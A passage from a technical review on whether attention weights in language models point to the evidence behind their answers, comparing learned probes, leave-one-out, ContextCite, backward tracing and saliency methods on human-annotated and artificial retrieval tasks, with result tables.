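The researchers' method, Jevidence, is a linear probe, the weighted sum of attention described earlier. It has two weights per head, or 640 for Jeff-1.1-Large. They fitted these weights on 44,747 other questions so that unit scores correlated with d within each question. The training used no human marks, and the training documents were much shorter than the test documents, with a median of 4 units compared with 36.

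The table shows Hit@1 for Jeff-1.1-Large. The last-token column sums the attention from the last token over all heads that can attend to the whole text.

| Dataset | Last token | BM25 | AT2 | Leave-one-out | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (short passages) | 17.2% | 73.2% | 27.9% | 77.8% | 84.4% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 31.6% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 81.4% |
| ContractNLI (contracts) | 11.7% | 30.1% | 50.0% | 84.5% | 91.7% |
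| HotpotQA (comparison questions) | 7.9% | 20.6% | 42.0% | 82.8% | 89.5% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 11.6% | 42.8% | 69.5% | 90.2% | 96.9% |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 21.8% | 18.0% | 80.6% | 69.3% | 94.9% |
| ConditionalQA (government guidance) | 10.6% | 41.6% | 57.5% | 78.2% | 92.1% |
| All | 15.6% | 39.2% | 54.9% | 78.4% | 90.3% |

Random ranking scored 9.9% overall, so attention from the last token was only slightly better than chance. Attention scored below simple word matching on every dataset except Evidence Inference. The probe's success on MultiRC is less impressive because BM25, which ranks text by shared words, achieved most of the same score. On the clinical trials and HotpotQA, shared words explain little of the probe's match with the human evidence.

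The result for clinical trials is very different from the one in 2019, when attention layers put less than 14% of their weight on the evidence in such reports. The measures differ, but Jeff-1.1-Large also answers 92.8% of these questions correctly, whereas the older networks gained little from reading the article. If a model has not learned to use the article to answer a question, its attention is unlikely to match the evidence for the answer.

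A ranking can have a high Hit@1 and still miss evidence that a reader needs. On the HotpotQA questions that Jeff-1.1-Large answered correctly, Recall@5 was 81.6%, so the top five units often lacked part of the evidence. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the top units included all of it.

In a wider comparison, the probe outperformed leave-one-out on 20 of the 24 models. ContextCite was a stronger competitor, reaching 86.4% on Jeff-1.1-Large and outperforming the probe on two of the eight models for which the researchers report every method: Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B (87.1% to 85.1%) and Qwen3.6-27B (81.2% to 77.9%). However, it took 68 to 88 times as long as the probe on the Gemma-based models.

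### Which tokens to read from

AT2 and the probe both learn a weight for each head, so most of the 35-point gap between them must come from something else. Cheng and colleagues changed AT2 into their probe one step at a time and averaged Hit@1 over eight models.

| Change | Hit@1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| AT2, reading the last token of the prompt | 46.8% |
| Use only layers in which tokens can attend to the whole text | 56.0% |
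| Train on deleting one unit at a time instead of random halves | 63.1% |
| Predict the change in probability instead of log-odds | 63.1% |
| Read the tokens before the last one instead of the last one | 83.5% |
| Average the last token with those before it | 84.1% |
| Give the last token its own set of weights | 85.4% |

More than half of the total gain came from moving the readout position by a few tokens. AT2 was at a disadvantage here because it is designed to average attention over a generated answer, and decision models don't generate one.

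The next table separates the effect of position from the effect of learning. The two columns of sums give every head the same weight, and the remaining columns use learned weights. The four-token sum covers the last four tokens.

| Model | Sum, last token | Sum, last four tokens | Learned, last token | Learned, tokens before it | Learned, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large (Gemma) | 15.6% | 76.4% | 63.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
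| Jeff-1.1-Medium (Gemma) | 21.7% | 86.5% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 16.6% | 80.9% | 48.9% | 90.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 19.7% | 83.1% | 62.2% | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 23.5% | 12.6% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 85.1% |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B | 64.9% | 45.3% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 13.5% | 52.9% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.8% | 14.7% | 55.5% | 73.3% | 73.8% |

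On the Gemma models, a plain sum over attention heads was nearly as good as the trained probe once it included the right tokens. On the Qwen models, the same sum did poorly, and on three of the four it was close to random. But learned weights brought all four Qwen models to at least 73.8%, so their attention contained information that weighting the heads equally had hidden. A researcher who used only the plain sum would have concluded that Gemma's attention identifies human evidence and Qwen's doesn't.

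The useful tokens have no content of their own. Prompts for the Gemma models end with markers that close the user's turn, open the model's turn and close an empty reasoning section. The model may collect the relevant text at one of these markers, so that the last token can take the result from there instead of from the document. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it resembles what Allchin found in small transformers, which resolved intermediate steps at earlier positions.

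The match can also depend on exactly how many of these tokens the probe reads. For Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B on FinQA, Hit@1 was 69.3% with eight preceding tokens and 93.5% with seven, a 24-point difference that is larger than many of the gaps between methods. The researchers chose eight without looking at human marks, by checking on other questions how well the probe's first choice matched the unit whose deletion mattered most.

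The learned weights are spread over many heads. The 10% of heads with the largest weights account for only 27 to 36% of the total, and heads in the middle layers tend to have larger weights than those in the first and last layers. This spread is compatible with the success of 16 selected heads in Zhang and colleagues' study. If many heads attend to similar text, a probe can divide the weight among them even though a few would be enough.

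Between 43 and 47% of the total weight is negative, meaning the probe subtracts the attention of the heads with negative weights. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that some heads point away from the evidence. Subtraction might instead correct for attention patterns that heads share. If several useful heads also attend to the first sentence whatever the question, subtracting a head that attends only to that sentence would cancel that part of their scores.

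### Evidence that the answer did not depend on

The probe finds human evidence more often than leave-one-out does, even though it learned only from leave-one-out scores. Repeated evidence is one reason. If sentences 7 and 10 of the bridge passage both gave Marsh's birthplace, leave-one-out could score both near zero. The probe has learned from thousands of other questions which heads tend to attend to text that matters, and those heads may still attend to both sentences.

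To test such explanations, Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by what happened when they deleted the annotated evidence. When deleting a single annotated unit lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, the probe led leave-one-out by only 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 points on Gemma-4-31B-it. Its lead was 20 to 30 points on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second in the other three groups:

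- Questions for which only deleting all the annotated units together had such an effect.
- Questions for which unmarked text also contained the evidence.
- The remaining questions, most of which the model could answer without the document.

The last group matters most for interpreting a match. If the model can answer without the document, its answer does not depend on the annotated sentence, however much attention that sentence gets. The probe's large lead in this group makes it better at finding evidence for a reader, but not at explaining the model's answer.

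The probe also found annotated evidence for many questions that the models answered incorrectly.

| Model | Wrong answers | Hit@1, correct answers | Hit@1, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 190 | 86.1% | 68.9% |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B | 352 | 90.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 578 | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 456 | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 722 | 74.5% | 71.3% |

For Jeff-1.1-Large, the overall averages imply that the figure for its 201 wrong answers was roughly 76%.

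The model may have used the evidence even when it made some of these errors. Of Gemma-4-12B-it's 578 wrong answers, 312 were on FinQA, where the model must calculate a number from a financial report. It could have taken the right figures and made an arithmetic mistake. Other wrong answers may have come from different text, and determining whether they did requires removing text.

In a further experiment, the researchers turned 550 FinQA questions into yes-or-no questions about a proposed value, which was correct, wrong or the letter x. The probe's ranking hardly changed. Leave-one-out found the evidence much less often when the value was wrong or x, with drops of 60% or more in some cases. One would expect this if a model can reject "x" without reading the report, because then no deletion changes its answer. The probe finds the row a reader would need, as Cheng and colleagues designed it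 to do, while leave-one-out measures whether the model's decision depended on that row.

### Training on human evidence

A method can also learn directly from human marks. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) adds a small network to a decision model built on a 380-million-parameter encoder, which processes the document and question together in both directions. This network, called an evidence head although it is not an attention head, uses the encoder's final vectors to predict which sentences support the chosen answer. Its training labels came partly from people and partly from a language model.

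The table compares it with three other methods on 889 questions with annotated evidence. Average precision is the measure earlier sections called AUPRC. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual changes in the answer's probability when sentences are removed.

| Method | Average precision | Top sentence is evidence | Correlation with removal effects |
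|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.25 | 14% | 0.09 |
| AT2 | 0.33 | 23% | 0.15 |
| ContextCite | 0.41 | 44% | 0.64 |
| Evidence head | 0.55 | 54% | Not measured |

With a version of the encoder trained with a different objective, the evidence head reached an average precision of 0.68 and ranked annotated evidence first for 74% of questions.

ContextCite followed the model's behaviour far more closely than the two attention methods did, but the evidence head agreed better with people. The head's advantage does not show what the encoder used, and Mohapatra points out that he did not test the head as an explanation of the decision. The advantage came from only two of the four datasets, and on ContractNLI the head's average precision was 0.28, compared with 0.52 for ContextCite.

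AT2 has a low correlation with removal effects, although it does well in generative models. The encoder may be part of the reason, since its document tokens can mix with the question and with each other in both directions before the final layers. The readout position could also matter, as it did in the decision models. Agreement with the human evidence also falls when the encoder gives the wrong answer, because the test still compares its ranking with the evidence for the correct answer.

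Human marks helped less in another comparison. Locate, a tool from Perplexity, learned to extract text from examples with known correct spans and needs its own pass through the model. On Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter decision model, Locate scored 90.9% on Hit@1, against 91.3% for Cheng and colleagues' probe, and 88.3% on Recall@5, against 86.0%. Locate had an advantage because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best of seven instructions for it.

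Attention patterns that match human marks can carry over to new tasks. Mihaila trained a small network to predict human rationales from the attention in BERT's last layer between each word and the special token that feeds the classifier, in both directions. The network learned from two tasks at a time and then marked words in a third. On hate speech, it reached an F1 of 0.47 without being trained on rationales for that task, compared with 0.40 for the best of 13 existing methods. BERT is far smaller than the models above, but the result fits AT2's finding that head weights transfer between tasks.

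All these methods score each unit separately, so they cannot show which units the model combined. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an alternative that scores pairs of tokens. In its fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence, and separate scores for the two words would miss the connection between them. The bridge question has a similar link between "Marsh" in sentence 3 and "Marsh" in sentence 7. A ranking that puts both sentences at the top matches the annotated evidence perfectly, but the model may have used them separately. Attention weights exist for this pair because tokens in sentence 7 can attend to tokens in sentence 3. The rankings for large language models discussed above omit these weights because they use attention only from tokens after the document.

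## Artificial tasks in which the sufficient evidence is known

Human annotators can overlook a valid set of evidence, so a mismatch between their annotations and a model's attention is hard to interpret. In an artificial task, the researcher writes the text so that certain records determine the answer, then masks the other records to check that the model still gives that answer. If the model's attention falls on other records, annotator error can't explain the mismatch.

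In a preprint, Allchin used this design in two sets of experiments, one on small transformers he trained from scratch and the other on pretrained models from the Qwen2.5, Yi and Gemma families.

### The five tasks

Each text for the small models has 32 blocks of 8 tokens. Each block contains some filler and one record, which stores a value under a two-token key. A query at the end contains a key, and the model must predict the value stored under it.

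| Task | What the text contains | Minimal sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single record | One record with the queried key | That record |
| Outdated records | Several records that give the key different values, of which the last is correct | The last of these records |
| Duplicates | Several identical records with the queried key | Any one of them |
| Chain | A record that points to a second record, which points to a third with the value | All three records |
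| Counting | Several records from one family, which the model must count | All records in the family |

Allchin trained five models that differed in their random starting point. Each has 6 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, and 10.7 million parameters. Four learned to follow chains, and he left the fifth out of the chain experiments.

Allchin hid blocks with the masking method described earlier. In the single-record task, hiding the relevant block changed the answer in 98% of the examples the models had solved, and hiding a different block chosen at random never did. Overwriting a record with filler had the same effect as masking it in all 200 examples Allchin checked.

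The counting task shows that evidence can be sufficient for a reader but not for the model. A person who sees all the records in the family can count them, but the small models failed even when only irrelevant blocks were missing. The comparisons with attention therefore cover the other four tasks.

In the single-record task, attention and masking agreed. The block that received the most attention from the answer position was the right one in 99% of solved examples when no other record shared part of the key. This case is easy, because simple word matching would also find the only record with the queried key.

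### Outdated records

In the outdated-records task, two earlier records gave different values for the queried key. For all five models, the smallest set of blocks with 90% of the attention included at least one of these records in every example. But a random set of the same size, 13 to 15 blocks, would include at least one about 70% of the time. The evidence Allchin measured by masking took up only about 1.5 blocks.

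The three blocks with the most attention included an outdated record in 70 to 99% of examples, depending on the model, whereas three blocks chosen at random would include one in 18%.

Allchin's explanation is that attention retrieves every record with the queried key, and later layers determine which is current. Attention to the older records may therefore be useful, much as a person might look at all the entries in a log to find the latest. But the last record alone is enough for the answer, so a list of the most attended blocks contains more than the minimal sufficient evidence.

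The pretrained models read ordinary sentences, such as "The code for NARO is 4821." Each text had 16 sentences, of which two gave outdated values for the name in the question and one gave the current value. The models chose between written answers. The last column of the table leaves out texts whose first sentence gives an outdated value, because the attention sink inflates that sentence's score.

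| Model | Correct answers | Answers that changed after hiding the current record | Outdated record got more attention than the current one | Same, without texts that begin with an outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 100% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 100% | 43% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 100% | 45% | Not reported |

Allchin overstates the result in concluding that attention favors outdated records over current ones. If attention ranked the three records at random, an outdated one would come first two-thirds of the time. An outdated record came first less often than that in both Qwen models, and about that often in Yi. There is still a mismatch between attention and the sufficient evidence, because the correct answers always depended on the current record and an outdated one often ranked above it.

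Gemma answered nearly every question correctly when only the current record was visible, so its low accuracy came from the outdated records. When Gemma gives an outdated value, attention to the record with that value may correctly show what the answer depended on, even though the record isn't evidence for the correct answer.

The sink had a much larger effect than the outdated records. On questions the models could answer from the full text, Allchin kept only the two records with the most attention. Accuracy fell to 50% for Qwen2.5-3B, 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37% for Yi. When he excluded the first record and kept the top two of the rest, accuracy was 95%, 95% and 92%.

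He also trained selectors, small networks like those described earlier, to choose two records. Some learned by imitating the model's attention and others from the known evidence. The table shows the accuracy of the two Qwen models on texts of 32 records when they could see only the two chosen records.

| Model and task | Imitating attention | Imitating attention, first record excluded | Trained on known evidence |
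|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, outdated records | 25% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outdated records | 23% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, single record | 31% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single record | 27% | 87% | 100% |

The correction removed the whole gap for outdated records, so attention's apparent failure there was due to the sink. It removed only part of the gap for single records.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied outdated values in longer conversations where a user changes a preference, for example from one learning style to another. In five models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards the old values, even when the models answered correctly.

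Guo and colleagues then tested whether they could identify the errors from attention. They measured how much of the attention on old and current values fell on the old ones, averaged over heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance, so this measure did not distinguish the model's wrong answers from its correct ones. Averaging over heads may have hidden a stronger signal in Llama.

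Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a closer link between attention and the answer. Five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to retrieve a number from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Liu picked the eight heads in each setting that attended most to this sentence when nothing surrounded it, then added other text and measured how much attention those heads still gave it. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention explained 35 to 58% of the variance in how far the correct number's log-probability fell, compared with 2 to 8% for the logarithm of the text's length.

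Most of the loss came from added sentences that gave the river a different code. The texts don't indicate which code is right, so a reader couldn't justify 4821 either. The result therefore shows that attention tracks how strongly a model favours one of several competing values. In texts without a competing value, where the models rarely failed, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. Liu did not change the attention weights, so the link is a correlation.

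### Duplicated evidence

Allchin studied repeated evidence by planting one, two or four copies of the relevant record and measuring how well the five small models agreed on the evidence. The table gives the average overlap (IOU) between pairs of models.

| Copies | Blocks with 90% of the attention | Blocks with the largest masking effects | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
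| 2 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The measured evidence includes every block that is enough for the answer by itself, so it can include all copies of such a block. Ranking blocks by the effect of hiding each one works worse as copies are added, because hiding one copy then changes almost nothing.

Attention's agreement is low partly because of the size of its sets. When Allchin took only the top three blocks in the outdated-records task, the models' attention agreed about as well as the measured evidence did (IOU 0.76). However, those three blocks usually included an outdated record, so high agreement does not mean a selection is right.

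Masking also can't show which copy a model used. If a head attends mostly to the second of four copies, the model may well have read the value there, but hiding that copy leaves the answer unchanged. The test can show at most which copies would have been enough.

Sufficient evidence is even harder to identify when a text contains more than one set of it. Allchin built texts with two separate chains of three records, either of which was enough to reach the answer. The models solved 82 to 100% of them. His main masking method found a complete chain in at most 7% of examples, because hiding a record from one chain left the other intact. The three most attended blocks contained a complete chain slightly more often, in 1 to 27% of examples.

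### Why attention can miss part of a chain

When the text contained a single chain, the four models that had learned the task reached 99 to 100% accuracy with its three records kept visible. They reached 41 to 98% when the three blocks that received the most attention from the answer position were kept instead, depending on the model and on how Allchin combined the heads. All four answered at least 98% of the questions correctly from the full text, so one could not tell from their accuracy that the attention of some would miss part of the evidence.

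Selecting more blocks sometimes lowered accuracy. For the model with the worst result, accuracy fell from 41% with three blocks to 26% with eight, because the extra blocks were distractors and the middle record was still missing.

The middle record can be missing because earlier layers have already followed the first steps of the chain and stored the result at a later position. To test this, Allchin let earlier positions read the whole text and limited only the answer position to its three most attended blocks. Accuracy was now 96 to 100%. Those blocks held what the answer position still needed to read, but the model had used other blocks to produce that information.

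These models often copy the only visible value, so the smallest sets that preserved the answer averaged about 1.5 blocks, fewer than the three in the chain. In the full text, however, hiding any one of the three records changed the answer 64 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The whole chain is therefore a better standard than the smallest sets for what the models depend on when they read the full text.

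Pretrained models can also pass information through intermediate positions. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the original day still influenced later predictions. In six of the nine, blocking the answer's attention to the first sentence left this influence intact, while blocking attention to that sentence from all later positions removed it. In these six, the original day reached the answer through the text in between, including the correction itself. In the other three models, blocking the answer's own attention to the first sentence removed at least half of the influence, so the information took a more direct route.

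*METER* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B. Blocking attention between the evidence and the answer options lowered the model's accuracy when done in the early layers but made no difference when done in the deep ones. Deep layers can therefore be the wrong place to look for the evidence, even though they gave the best rankings on HotpotQA.

A model can also solve a chain with every step visible at the last position, as a small trained transformer does in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025). In the second layer, the last position attends to the intermediate item, and in the third it uses that item to find the final answer. A researcher who combined the attention from these two layers would find both parts of the evidence.

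The training task may affect which solution a model learns. Allchin made a harder version of his chain task, with the records in random order and two distracting chains. A selector that imitated the attention of a model trained on this version reached 97% accuracy, nearly matching a selector trained on the known evidence. However, only one of his two models learned the harder task, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

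### Tracing attention backwards

If the chain is spread over several layers, a method that combines their attention weights might recover it. Allchin's backward trace starts with a score of 1 at the answer position and 0 everywhere else. It then goes from the last layer to the first and updates the score of each position j:

r(j) ← max(r(j), max over i of r(i) · A(i, j))

A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, averaged over the layer's heads. A position's final score is the product of the weights along the strongest path from the answer. A block's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

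In the bridge passage, suppose each sentence is one position and the model has two layers. In the second layer, the answer position gives 0.50 of its attention to sentence 7, 0.15 to sentence 5 and 0.02 to sentence 3. In the first layer, sentence 7 gives 0.60 to sentence 3. The path from the answer through sentence 7 to sentence 3 scores 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. If no other path is stronger, sentence 3 ranks above the distractor, and the top two sentences are the correct evidence.

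The table shows how accurate the four small models were on chains when only three blocks stayed visible.

| How the three blocks were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known chain | 99–100% |
| Largest masking effects | 98–99% |
| Backward trace | 90–99% |
| Attention from the answer position | 41–98% |
| Attention rollout | 24–99% |
| Random | 4–8% |

Rollout also combines the layers, but it sums all the paths between two positions, so many weak paths can outweigh the one that matters. The backward trace nearly closed the gap with one run of the model instead of one per block.

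The trace did not help exclude outdated records. Its top three blocks included an outdated record in 91 to 100% of examples, even more often than with attention from the answer position. The trace follows the strongest attention, and a model can attend strongly to a record without using it to answer.

It also failed on chains in pretrained models. Allchin used texts of 16 sentences in which two were needed, as in the bridge question, and the sentence with the answer never mentioned the name in the question. Single heads worked much better. He chose a head for each model by showing the model 200 other examples, with the sentences in four different orders, and picking the head whose most attended sentence was most reliably part of the chain. The table shows how often the top two sentences were the correct pair and, in brackets, the model's accuracy when it saw only those two. It covers only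 questions that the models could answer from the full text.

| Model | Attention averaged over heads | Backward trace | Selected head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% (34%) | 1% (33%) | 39% (76%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% (34%) | 7% (34%) | 65% (72%) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 6% (48%) | 10% (67%) | 71% (87%) |

A random pair would be correct about 1% of the time. With the correct pair, all three models answered every question correctly.

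The averages had hidden a signal in individual heads, as in the Qwen decision models. The trace may have failed for the same reason, since it averages over heads at every layer. Adding more heads to the selection could make it less accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 16 heads together found the correct pair in only 41% of examples.

Finding a useful head didn't require labelled evidence. When Allchin chose heads by whether they attended to records that changed the answer when masked, he got the same head in all three models.

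The accuracy figures overstate how good the selected heads are. Qwen2.5-3B answered 76% of the questions correctly, although the full chain was visible in only 39% of them. The record with the answer was visible in 81%, and the model could probably often guess from that record alone.

### A stress test with irrelevant text

Artificial tasks can also test methods that go beyond reading attention weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long passage of unrelated text and asked the model for it. They then used several methods to score each token's contribution to the answer. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the question and the sentence containing the password.

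The table shows results for Mistral-7B. AtMan changes the attention to individual tokens and measures the effect on the output. AT2 uses the learned head weights described earlier. The researchers' own method, attention bias optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number to each token's attention scores. It tunes these numbers to make the answer more likely, while penalising large values so that most stay small. ABO then uses each token's tuned number as its score.

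| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 27.8% | 15.4% |

Every method gave most of its score to irrelevant text, even at 1,000 tokens. In one AT2 example, much of that score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

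Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the existing methods become much less reliable as texts get longer. The hit ratio exaggerates the decline because, like attention mass, it tends to fall as irrelevant text is added. AT2 gave the average relevant token about 3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about 8 times at 10,000, so by this measure it distinguished them better in the longer texts.

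Because the hit ratio counts the whole system prompt as relevant, it can also credit a method for giving a high score to the wrong text, such as an attention sink at the first token. Scoring the sentence with the password separately would be a stricter test.

ABO did best at every length, but its scores measure something slightly different from the others. They show which tokens would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more. A model that already attends enough to a sentence may gain little from attending to it further.

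## Changing the attention weights

If an answer depends on the text with the highest attention weights, moving those weights elsewhere should change the answer. In 2019, three research groups tested this on classifiers, most of which had an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Later studies changed the weights through training instead, by penalising attention that differed from what people had marked.

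### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on film reviews, news, hospital records and question answering. Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held most of the attention.

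For each text, "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the difference came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 when the attention was moved to other words, mainly "was".

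The last step of such a model helps explain this. For a task with two labels, it is roughly

p = σ(Σ α(t) · z(t))

where α(t) is the attention weight on word t, z(t) is a score computed from the vector at that word, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose "waste" has a score of −9, every other word has a score of 0, and half of the attention is on "waste". The total is −4.5 and p is 0.01. Moving that half to "was" would raise p to 0.5. But a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer, so every position may already reflect that the review is negative. If all the scores lie between −4.6 and −4.4, p stays near 0.01 for any weights whatsoever.

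In that situation the prediction may still depend on "waste", because deleting the word from the review could change the scores at every position. So an unchanged output shows that the choice of weights mattered little at that layer, but not that the highlighted word was unimportant.

There were exceptions. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words in these records strongly indicate the illness. They also concede that the attention layer might never produce the weights their search found.

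### Rank correlation as a test of attention

Jain and Wallace also compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges below cover the different labels.

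| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradients, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Attention agreed with gradients much better in a model that processed each word separately, which again suggests that mixing between words weakens the agreement. The researchers also held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so the gradients leave out part of a word's influence.

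A low tau is weak evidence against attention, since tau counts every pair of units equally and most pairs contain no evidence. Suppose two methods both rank the evidence in the bridge passage, sentences 3 and 7, first and second, and order the other eight sentences at random. Their expected tau is only 17/45, or 0.38, even though they agree perfectly about the evidence. With 100 sentences it would be 0.04. Tau can also be high when two methods disagree about what matters. If one ranks a sentence first and the other ranks it fifth, with the remaining nine in the same order, tau is 0.82.

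Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) also objected, in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, that the methods used as a standard may not agree with each other either. On DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, attention rollout had a tau of 0.05 to 0.27 with five other methods, but LIME and DeepLIFT had a tau of only 0.00 to 0.15 with each other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, reached only 0.04 to 0.18. In one review sentence, the methods highlighted roughly the same words but had an average tau of 0.01.

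The objection is weaker for the recurrent networks that Jain and Wallace studied. Neely and colleagues tested such a network on film reviews and found that the other five methods agreed fairly well with each other, with a tau of 0.44 to 0.97, while attention reached only 0.11 to 0.25 with any of them. However, some of those five methods share much of their mathematics and would agree for that reason.

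Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the results match their intuition for the task. That would test plausibility, but a model can reach its answer in a way no one finds intuitive.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's top label changed. The tasks were sorting questions by topic and predicting review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

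The first experiments used models that attend to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention left the label unchanged in 86 to 91% of documents. In 8 to 12% of documents, removing that sentence changed the label but removing a randomly chosen one did not. The reverse happened in at most 3%. High attention was therefore informative, but a single sentence seldom decided the label. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to label it.

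The researchers then removed attention weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with ranking by the product of that gradient and the weight.

The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than a random order but more than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the documents. In all 16, it did better than attention on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it did worse. The gradient ranking has an advantage in this test because it estimates how the decision responds to a change in each weight, and the test changes those weights.

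The methods' ranking can change when researchers hide text instead. In Edin and colleagues' medical coding study, attention scored higher on comprehensiveness than the product of attention weight and gradient (AttGrad).

Even with the better rankings, the label often changed only after many weights were removed. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their label until nearly every weight was gone. The label changed much sooner in models whose vectors mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still in models with no mixing, where ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent networks spread the useful signal over many positions. Many removals may therefore be necessary because several positions carry the same information, rather than because the model needed many words.

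### Stricter baselines

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, after detaching them from the layers that compute them. A film review has 179 tokens on average, so there are about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Finding a combination that preserves the output is easy, and doing so does not show that any trained model would use that combination.

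Their second objection was that an alternative explanation does not make the original one wrong. If sentences 7 and 10 of the bridge passage both gave Marsh's birthplace, a model could take the answer from either. Moving attention from one to the other would not change the answer, "Portugal", but the original weights might still correctly show which sentence the model used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with equal attention weights on every position. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights could hardly have changed much there, so they dropped both datasets. They also trained the model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between runs, which makes the large differences found by Jain and Wallace's search less surprising.

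They then trained an entire rival model to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. Its loss was

L = TVD(p′, p) − λ · KL(α′ ‖ α)

where p and α are the original's predictions and attention weights, and p′ and α′ are the rival's. The first term measures the difference between the predictions and the second the difference between the weights. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. The table gives the results for λ = 0.001.

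| Dataset | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, rival | Divergence of the rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| Review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

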